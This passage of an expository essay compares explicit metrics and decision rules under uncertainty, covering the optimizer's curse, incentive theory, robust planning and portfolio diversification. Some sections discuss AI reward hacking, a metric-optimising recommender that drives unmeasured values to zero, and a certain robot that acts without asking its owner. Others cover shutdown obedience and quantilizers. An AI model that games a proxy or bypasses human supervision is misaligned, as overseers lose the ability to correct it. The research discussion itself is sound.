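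A defender can insist that Ana was following one rule throughout, such as "do whatever seems best after reflection". That rule would have fitted her equally well if she had stayed at the law firm or chosen some other career. Like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, it fits whatever the agent does, including any change of goals, so we learn nothing about the agent by calling the rule fixed.

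Some substantive standards may survive all of Ana's revisions. For example, she might never accept a career that depended on cruelty, however much she came to enjoy the work. Part of her aim would then be fixed, but that part would rule out very few jobs and wouldn't give her a score for comparing the rest.

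## Theory of what goes wrong when the stated metric is incomplete

A council that settles on one formula still has to estimate its terms, and the formula may leave out things residents value. Theorists have modelled both problems, and in some models people do better without a stated metric.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose the council's engineers estimate the net benefit of each flood plan, and their errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the plan with the highest estimate will still, on average, deliver less than estimated, because a plan is more likely to rank first if the engineers have overestimated it.

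In the simplest example, every option has a true value of 0, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If the engineers' errors have a standard deviation of 2 million, the best-looking of three equally good plans will seem worth about 1.7 million more than it is. With ten plans, the gap is about 3.1 million.

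Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that also covers options with unequal true values. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero, so its own overestimate averages zero or more.

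The overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, people who choose the highest estimate pick the best option 73% of the time. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average overestimate in that case from 0.22 to 0.54. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. If all the engineers' estimates depend on the same river forecast, a mistake in the forecast will tend to move them up or down together.

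*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits the expected score of the top-scoring option into the best true value and a premium that comes purely from selection. If people score equally good options over many rounds and add up the scores, the first quarter of the rounds produces half of that premium.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If the engineers know equally little about every plan, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The council goes wrong if it trusts the winning estimate when deciding whether to build anything, or if some estimates are much less reliable than others.

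Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the council believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule, and then choose the plan with the highest revised value. Suppose that plans like these are usually worth about 3 million, with a standard deviation of 2 million. If the errors are also normally distributed, the revised value is

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

where m is the usual value, τ its standard deviation, V the estimate and σ the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

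| Plan | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the estimate | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Wall | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The wall has the higher estimate, but the council should build the levee, which has the higher value once the estimates are revised in light of the council's prior beliefs. If those beliefs are right, the revised value of the chosen plan is right on average. If the council instead thought that the values of such plans had a standard deviation of 20 million, it would hardly adjust the estimates and would build the wall. Ben-Haim asks where these prior probabilities are supposed to come from.

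### Rewarding the work that someone can measure

The Bayesian correction can't help if the formula omits something. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied a common case, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They take the example of a school that considers paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

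In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-level thinking. The test measures only the first, with some random error ε, so the score is x = t₁ + ε. The school pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each point. The teacher chooses how to divide her effort, knowing that it costs her C(t₁, t₂). The school then sets α to make the following total as large as possible:

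B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

B is the value of the teaching, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the test's error. The last term is the burden of having a salary that depends partly on luck. The best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes the other more tiring. For each unit of effort that the reward adds to basic skills, the teacher takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from higher-level thinking.

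Here are some invented cases with B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal to 1.

| How the tasks interact | C₁₂ | Value of higher-level thinking (B₂) | Best reward (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| No interaction | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 3 | −0.29 |

In the fourth case, each unit of effort added to basic skills is worth 1 but takes half a unit away from higher-level teaching, which is worth 2 per unit. The gain and loss cancel, so the school should pay a flat salary. A more accurate test wouldn't change this, because σ² appears only in the formula's denominator and the numerator is zero. The formula assumes that the teacher does some higher-level teaching without extra pay. If she did none, rewarding basic skills couldn't reduce it.

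Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result about a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her. For a fixed fee, he will work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he splits them between speed and care. If she pays even a small bonus for finishing on time, he spends all his hours on speed. She should therefore pay a fixed fee and tell him how to divide his time, even if he doesn't mind risk.

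These results don't always favour abandoning measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who can divide the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards in the first. They cite research on electronics firms which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm would employ its own salespeople or use independent agents. This finding fits the model, but it's indirect evidence because it concerns how firms organise sales, not how well rewards work.

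### Optimising a metric that leaves things out

The teacher keeps some interest in the unmeasured task, but a machine that pursues a formula may give such tasks no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world to raise a metric covering only some of the attributes its owner values. In the paper's example, a company wants a recommendation system to produce advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four amounts, but space and attention are limited, so the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100. The company's metric includes only revenue and engagement.

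The figures below follow one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric rises throughout, but the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked the system only in its first months would conclude that the metric worked.

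Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the metric will be at its minimum. That may be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. Their main theorem says when the true value must eventually fall below any level you care to name. It relies on several assumptions:

- The owner values every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up limited resources.
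- The metric never changes, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- For any level of true value, the achievable states that reach it lie within a bounded region. Roughly, going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

The last condition holds if, among other things, each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it takes, as the robot produces more of it. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete metric forever while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

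One of the two remedies in the same model is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen metric is then a real gain. But the robot would need to know what the omitted attributes are, and the metric was incomplete because nobody could list them.

The owner can also keep changing the metric. At each stage she includes the attributes for which a little more of the scarce resource would add the most value. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement add seven times as much as diversity and well-being. Midway, all four add the same, and she should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that she gains at every stage if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to keep up. If it may waste resources, switching it off at once is safest in the worst case. In this model, an explicit metric that changes is therefore better than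 one that stays fixed, though the owner must be able to tell which attributes currently matter most.

### When improving a proxy can't make things worse

A designer might hope for a simpler proxy that is safe however hard an agent pursues it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

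"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because each room it counts is worth as much as the one it ignores.

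This proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can vary its probabilities of acting freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if either reward rates them all equally. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

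With a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires the policies to differ in more than one respect. If they differ only in how much time a robot spends in the kitchen, any reward must rise with kitchen time, fall with it or stay the same. Two rewards that change with kitchen time must then rank the policies identically or in exactly reverse order. Even where a safe proxy exists, the designer may not be able to recognise it without knowing the true ranking.

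The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for mistaken predictions. Suppose the council's formula captures everything residents value, but its model of the river is slightly wrong. The council may then rank the levee above the wall even though the wall would do better. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the range of policies is large enough. For a finite list of policies, no simple condition is known to rule them out. The paper also finds a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping this kind of error small.

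Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if a dishwashing robot could, in theory, lose points by solving climate change, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that. They also cite tests of flawed proxies that other researchers built by hand, in which optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

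*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. It is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this test, the proxy that counts two rooms is safe unless the reference robot already cleans more than two rooms on average. The paper proves that its method of correcting a proxy with feedback rules out this kind of hacking. This guarantee is much more useful to a town, which mainly wants to avoid ending up worse off than under its usual way of deciding.

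### Treating the metric as evidence

The Bayesian correction treats an estimate as evidence of an option's value. An agent can treat its whole metric the same way, as evidence of what someone wants. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Carrying it out has an expected value of 2. If the robot asks first and its owner never makes mistakes, she will allow the plan only if it is worth 10, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

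If she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still more than acting alone. But a robot certain that the plan was worth 10 would expect 10 from acting and only 7 from asking. It would therefore act without asking her, and she couldn't stop it if its metric were wrong.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a general version of this in a model where a robot learns what a person wants from her stated preferences. If she is perfectly rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function instead of relying on a single best guess.

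They also show why the robot should let her leave options unranked. If she has to choose between two answers she can't compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will then judge her to be less rational than she is, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

The paper's last proposal concerns shutdown. If obeying an instruction to shut down is only one term in a sum, a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. The proposal is therefore to rank options by obedience first, and by the value of the task only when they are equally obedient. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, because no gain on the task can compensate for ignoring the instruction, so no ordinary utility function can represent the aim even though it is stated precisely.

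### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

An agent can also limit how hard it optimizes a flawed metric. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version of satisficing in which the agent is called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other share.

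Suppose 1,000 flood plans are equally typical of what engineers propose, and one has a cost of 1,000 million that the council's formula omits.

| Way of choosing | Average hidden cost if the flawed plan scores highest |
|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 1 million |
| A random plan from the top 10% | 10 million |
| The plan with the highest score | 1,000 million |

An agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by the stated metric, makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Its expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor shows that no other method with the same limit on harm scores better on the stated metric. The limit holds whatever the metric omits, so the agent's designer doesn't need to list the missing attributes.

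However, quantilization depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. If ordinary plans are dangerous, ten times their average harm may be ruinous. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In the example, a council that chose from the top 10% on 70 separate occasions would probably pick the flawed plan at least once.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Sometimes no complete ranking can respect everything people care about, however carefully they write it. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) takes examples from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which we can illustrate with four populations.

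| Population | Members | Principle | Ranking it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A million people with a welfare of 100 | Some excellent population is at least as good as any whose members have lives barely worth living | P at least as good as S |
| Q | The same million at 101, and many more people at 1 | Making everyone better off and adding worthwhile lives isn't bad | Q at least as good as P |
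| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 | If enough people are badly off, equality can justify a loss to the few who are well off | R at least as good as Q |
| S | As many people as in R, all at 3 | It is better if everyone is better off | S better than R |

These rankings form a circle, so any formula that ranks all four populations must break at least one of the principles. A machine that learned its formula from people's judgements would have the same problem.

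Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons open, and proves that at least two must stay open. If the agent left only P and S unranked, the other three comparisons would imply that S is better than P. He also considers an agent that assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of a violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n principles, this minimum is 1/n.

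These proofs assume that people want to keep all the principles. Some philosophers reject one, and accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much. An agent that can't rank its options might do nothing, ask for help or choose at random, and he admits that none of these is ideal. He conjectures that agents with uncertain aims would be less inclined to take power away from others.

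### What the remedies still have to state

A defender of metrics can point out that all these remedies are mathematical. The Bayesian council needs prior probabilities, the quantilizer needs a score and a base distribution, and Eckersley's agent needs either a partial ranking or probabilities over complete ones. Most of the theorems also assume a true utility or reward function, because showing that the proxy made things worse requires one. We can learn little from them about someone like Ana, who may not yet have a settled aim for a metric to misrepresent.

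But an analyst may need mathematics to justify a rule that someone else can follow without it. The homeowner can pay her contractor a fixed fee and ask him to take care, without writing down B or calculating α. The council can ask residents before it does anything unusual, as the uncertain robot would, without assigning probabilities to what they might want. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, both can do well in the theorist's model without using its formula.

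Taylor's guarantee that hidden harm won't exceed ten times the usual amount applies only to an agent that draws from the top tenth of a known distribution. A council that simply resolves to avoid extreme plans gives up that guarantee. It may be nearly as safe, but it can't calculate how much risk it is taking.

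## Decision rules for unknown probabilities, compared by simulation

The Bayesian council needs prior probabilities, and the quantilizer needs a base distribution. Decision theorists have devised rules for people who have neither, or who can't agree on them. We can try these rules on the flood table, where the payoffs in millions at three successively higher river levels are 10, 4 and −10 for doing nothing; 6, 6 and 0 for the levee; and 2, 3 and 4 for the wall.

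### Worst cases and regrets

Under maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed, the council chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst results are −10 for doing nothing, 0 for the levee and 2 for the wall, so it builds the wall. The rule is so cautious that the council would still build the wall if the levee brought 1,000 million in the first two cases. But the council has very little to work out, because it only needs to know which of any two results is worse, not by how much.

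Leonard Savage's alternative, minimax regret, compares options within each case. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any option would have brought in that case.

| Option | Regret if river rises little | Moderately | A lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Levee | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wall | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The council chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it builds the levee. It now has to judge how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. If it thought that 10 million was only as good as 5, and 6 million only as good as 4.5, the wall's largest regret would shrink to 3 while the levee's stayed at 4, and it would build the wall.

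Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes moving the town uphill, which would bring −10, −5 or 12 million. A council using the regret rule wouldn't choose this, because its largest regret is 20. But the proposal raises the best possible result from 4 to 12 if there is a large rise, so the levee's largest regret becomes 12 while the wall's stays at 8. The council switches from the levee to the wall without learning anything about the river. No fixed set of probabilities and utilities would explain a strict preference for the levee before the proposal and for the wall after it.

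The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighting the best and worst results of each option. If the weight on the best result is below 0.5, the council builds the wall. Between 0.5 and about 0.71 it builds the levee, and above that it does nothing.

### Options that are good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose a council requires an option that never does worse than break even. If it considers doing nothing, then the levee, then the wall, it rejects doing nothing, accepts the levee and stops. If it had considered the wall first, it would have built the wall.

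Planners often use a version that does compare all the options, called the domain criterion. They choose a threshold and count the cases in which each option reaches it. The next table compares this criterion with the other rules and with expected value. The three numbers in brackets are the probabilities of a small, moderate and large rise.

| Rule | Do nothing | Levee | Wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
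| Maximin (worst result) | −10 | 0 | 2 | Wall |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 14 | 4 | 8 | Levee |
| Share of cases that reach 8 million | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Share of cases that reach 5 million | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Levee |
| Share of cases that reach 1 million | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Wall |
| Expected value (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 6.2 | 5.4 | 2.5 | Do nothing |
| Expected value (equal chances) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Levee |
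| Expected value (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | −5.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | Wall |

The council can therefore get any of the three answers by changing its threshold, just as it can by changing its probabilities. A council unsure of its threshold could also give each possible threshold a probability, as in the uncertain-target model.

Counting cases works like assuming they are equally likely, so the result depends on how the engineers divide up the possible futures. If they split the first column into four columns with the same figures, doing nothing averages 5.7 million and building the levee averages 5.0 million, so the council does nothing.

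*Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) drops more assumptions than any of these rules. It lets people score each outcome separately on several targets, such as money, safety and the look of the riverside, and some scores may show only an order. As with other incomplete preferences, one plan beats another only if it comes out ahead under every probability distribution and utility function that fits people's answers. Some plans stay unranked, although the method can rank more of them than a simple check of whether one plan is at least as good on every target in every case. The council still has to score every outcome on every target.

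### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory. Under this theory, the council starts with its best estimate, sets the minimum outcome it will accept, and works out how wrong the estimate can be before each option falls below that minimum. It chooses the option that would still meet the minimum with the largest error in the estimate.

Suppose the council's best estimate is a moderate rise, each neighbouring column is one step away, and results change linearly between columns. If the council requires 3 million, the levee meets the requirement even when the estimate is off by half a step, because its benefit falls from 6 million to 0 over the step to a large rise. Doing nothing allows an error of only a fourteenth of a step. The wall allows no error, since it brings exactly 3 million at the estimate and less if the river rises less. The council therefore builds the levee. If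 it requires only 2 million, the wall meets the requirement in every column, while the levee allows an error of two thirds of a step, so the council builds the wall. The choice switches from the wall to the levee at a requirement of 2.4 million.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap "voodoo decision theory." He argues that the method covers only values near an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, is likely to be badly wrong. He also argues that it is a form of maximin, because the council looks at the worst result for each size of error.

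Ben-Haim replies that info-gap isn't a worst-case analysis. If uncertainty has no known limit, there may be no worst case, and the council wants an adequate result rather than the best one. Defenders add that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, and that people benefit from knowing how wrong it could be.

Sniedovich has proved that the info-gap calculation can be written as a maximin problem, but its advice can still differ from Wald's. Maximin over the whole table favours the wall, while info-gap with a requirement of 3 million favours the levee. The objection about the estimate is more serious. If the council's best estimate were a large rise, then with the same requirement the wall would tolerate a full step and both other options would fail at once. The council would also not learn how bad the outcomes get once an option fails.

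McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, agree that info-gap is too local for deep uncertainty and leave it out of their comparison of rules. They add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. The council would have to decide, for example, how large an error in the price of concrete equals one step in the river's rise.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making as a procedure for a whole planning process. A traditional analysis starts with a forecast and uses it to rank the options. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend a different approach for futures that are hard to predict. Planners start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail:

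1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about, and agree on one or more models that connect them.
2. Analysts run the models for each option under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, and store the results.
3. They define failure, for example as a cost or regret above some level, and use statistical methods to find a simple description of the futures in which a plan fails.
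4. Everyone compares the strengths and weaknesses of the options and looks for better ones, such as a plan with extra measures to take if the river starts rising faster.
5. The analysts test the new plans, and the process repeats.

This helps people find out which disagreements matter. Suppose the council's residents disagree about the chance of a large rise but think the other two cases are equally likely. By expected value, doing nothing is best if that chance is below about 9%, the levee is best between 9% and 47%, and the wall is best above that. A resident who says 15% and one who says 40% can therefore both vote for the levee. They still need to agree on the figures in the table, or check whether the levee is best under both sets of figures.

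Lima's water utility, SEDAPAL, used this approach to test a $2.3 billion programme, drawn up in 2013, to increase the city's water supply between 2015 and 2044. Working with the World Bank in 2014 and 2015, it tested the programme against a range of long-term trends in climate and demand. *Robust decision-making in the water sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) reports that the utility could postpone lower-priority investments until new information about climate and demand became available. The analysis also helped SEDAPAL win support from regulators and budget agencies. According to the paper, it drew attention to pricing and demand management, which traditional utilities find difficult.

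These are the analysts' own accounts of how their work influenced a utility, written too early to show whether Lima got a more reliable supply. A plan can also pass thousands of tests and still be weak against a risk they left out, and this study had such a gap. *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru*, an account of later work with the utility, notes that the earlier study looked at long-term trends and at infrastructure for increasing supply, and that the master plan hadn't specifically considered how the utility would manage droughts.

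### How much the choice of rule matters

McPhail and colleagues break each rule into three steps. The analyst first converts the results into regrets, converts them into passes and failures, or leaves them as they are. She then selects some or all of the scenarios, and finally combines their results into one number. Whichever rule she uses, she has to specify the options, the scenarios and a measure of performance.

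They then compared ten rules on three water systems. For Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 ways of increasing the water supply in 125 scenarios, judging each by the share of years in which supply would meet demand. For Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 policies for releasing water in 28 scenarios, scoring flood prevention and irrigation separately. For the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 plans in 3,000 scenarios. The table shows how often two rules ranked a pair of plans the same way.

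| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and the average result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and the average result | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| The average result and "peakedness" | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

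Maximin did so poorly in Adelaide because many of the plans never met demand in the worst scenario. Maximin ranks those plans equally, so much of the disagreement consists of ties rather than reversed rankings. "Peakedness" measures how the results are spread out, which the average does not. McPhail and colleagues found that rules usually agreed if they combined results in the same way and disagreed if they didn't.

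These figures may overstate how much the choice of rule matters to a council. Earlier studies had already selected the plans by optimisation, which would have removed many bad ones that every rule ranks low. The council also needs only the top plan, while the percentages cover every pair. McPhail and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier comparisons. In a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins, expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based rule led to similar results, but in several later studies the choice of measure changed the decision or its trade-offs.

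*How robust is a robust policy?* tests five measures on a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and recommends using several at once. Its preferred measures report average performance and the spread around it separately, so that people can see the trade-off between them. *rapid.robustness.analysis package* documents software functions that analysts can now use to check how their ranking of the options changes with the measure or the set of scenarios. Neither approach shows which measure the council should trust when the measures disagree.

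### Equal division against fourteen optimising models

Investors also have to act on uncertain estimates, but researchers can replay market history to see how each rule would have done. In about the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third readily available. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out a method that is better in theory. It lets an investor calculate the best return for any level of risk if she knows each asset's average return, how much it varies and how it moves with the others. In practice she has to estimate these figures from past prices.

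DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with Markowitz's method and its extensions, 14 models in all. They used seven datasets of monthly returns, which covered such things as American industries and national stock markets. At each step they estimated a model from the previous 60 or 120 months, recorded what its portfolio earned in the next month, and moved forward a month. They scored the results in three ways:

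- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation.
- The certainty equivalent is the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.
- Turnover is the amount of trading the portfolio requires.

None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division on any of these scores. According to *1/N*, a 2006 draft of the paper, Markowitz's method would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 for a set of American stock sectors with perfect hindsight. With estimates from past data, its ratio was only 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal division.

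The draft has an example that explains why. Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, vary equally and have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Now suppose the investor overestimates the first asset's return as 9%. For two equally variable assets with estimated returns μ₁ and μ₂ and correlation ρ, the method puts this share into the first:

(μ₁ − ρμ₂) / [(μ₁ − ρμ₂) + (μ₂ − ρμ₁)] = 0.0108 / (0.0108 − 0.0091) ≈ 6.35

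She puts 635% of her money into the first asset, raising the extra 535% by borrowing the second asset and selling it. As with the optimizer's curse, the calculation favours whatever she has overestimated, but here she can also bet many times her wealth on the mistake.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50. That is 250 and 500 years. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached similar figures from a formula. If N is the number of assets, T the number of months of data and S the best possible Sharpe ratio, then for large N and T the estimated portfolio achieves roughly this fraction of S:

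√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(TS²))]

Suppose there are 25 assets and the best possible monthly ratio is 0.144, close to that of the American stock market. With 120 months of data, the estimated portfolio achieves about 27% of the best ratio. If equal division achieves 85%, which Yuan and Zhou think is quite possible, the investor needs about 3,200 months of data for the estimated portfolio to match it.

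### Later challenges

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023 and included trading costs. With 120 months of past data, the original strategies beat equal division by a statistically significant margin 19 times on the Sharpe ratio, up from 5 in the original study, and 12 times on the certainty equivalent, up from 2. They think the wins increased because markets have been more volatile. The 19 wins came from 72 comparisons. If no strategy were really better, about seven of the 72 would still pass their loosest test by chance. Eight of the wins came from a single dataset, and no strategy won on every dataset.

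More data helped a lot in some cases. When Gelmini and Uberti used all the past data available at each date instead of only the last 120 months, the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's method on American industries rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal division. So the original result depends partly on how much history the models could use.

Other research also limits the conclusion. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) reports other researchers' objection that the 2009 study's design inherently disadvantaged Markowitz's method. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* found that some versions of the method beat equal division in China's A-share market, with a clear advantage when there were many assets. Yuan and Zhou beat equal division by mixing it with an estimated portfolio, but only when there were few assets relative to the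 number of months of data.

Theorists have also found conditions under which equal division is the best choice, or close to it. Yuan and Zhou prove that its Sharpe ratio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) proves that equal division gives the lowest possible variance when every row in the table of the assets' variances and covariances has the same total, and reports that many real datasets nearly meet this condition.

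*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) links equal division to worst-case rules. An investor who prepares for the worst among a range of possible models moves closer to equal division as that range widens, and reaches it in the limit. Someone who splits her money equally may therefore be choosing as an extremely cautious optimiser would, without having written down an objective. According to the same paper, however, equal division can beat the estimated optimum while being far from the true one.

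### What a simulated comparison can establish

DeMiguel and colleagues needed a score, as the experimenter with the maze did, but an investor who divides her money equally does not need one. Their study is good evidence that an agent can do well on an explicit measure without calculating it, at least when the agent has too little data to calculate it accurately. The investor still relied on someone to choose the list of assets, and that person presumably had some idea of what makes a good investment.

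Which strategy does best against equal division also depends on the score. In Gelmini and Uberti's main test, the strategy that most often beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio was one they had added, which gives each asset an equal share of the total risk. On the certainty equivalent, it was Markowitz's method with a ban on selling borrowed shares.

A modeller who compares rules for the town also has to choose the futures she tests them on. Suppose she simulates thousands of floods and scores each rule by its average net benefit. If the three futures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the regret rule's levee earns 5.4 million and maximin's wall earns 2.5 million. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the levee earns 1.8 million and the wall earns 3.6 million. She could avoid choosing probabilities by scoring each rule by its worst result, but then no rule could beat maximin,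 because maximin always picks the option whose worst result is best.

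## Experiments with people given specific, vague or exploratory goals

Unlike an investment rule, people can get tired or lose interest, so a target may change how hard they try as well as what they choose. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s by giving people different goals for the same task. Much of their work tests goal-setting theory, which the American psychologist Edwin Locke set out in 1968 and later developed with Gary Latham. According to the theory, people who accept a hard goal will do better than people with an easy one, and a specific, hard goal will produce better results than no goal or a vague one such as "do your best".

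### A number against "do your best"

Suppose the town recruits 100 volunteers to fill sandbags. An experimenter picks 50 at random and asks each to fill 40 bags an hour, which is difficult but possible. She asks the other 50 to do their best. Because she picked at random, the two groups should be about equally strong and willing at the start, so a large difference in the number of bags they fill probably comes from the goal.

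Researchers usually report the difference between such groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If the average is 34 bags for the volunteers with a target and 30 for the others, and the standard deviation is 8, then d is 0.5.

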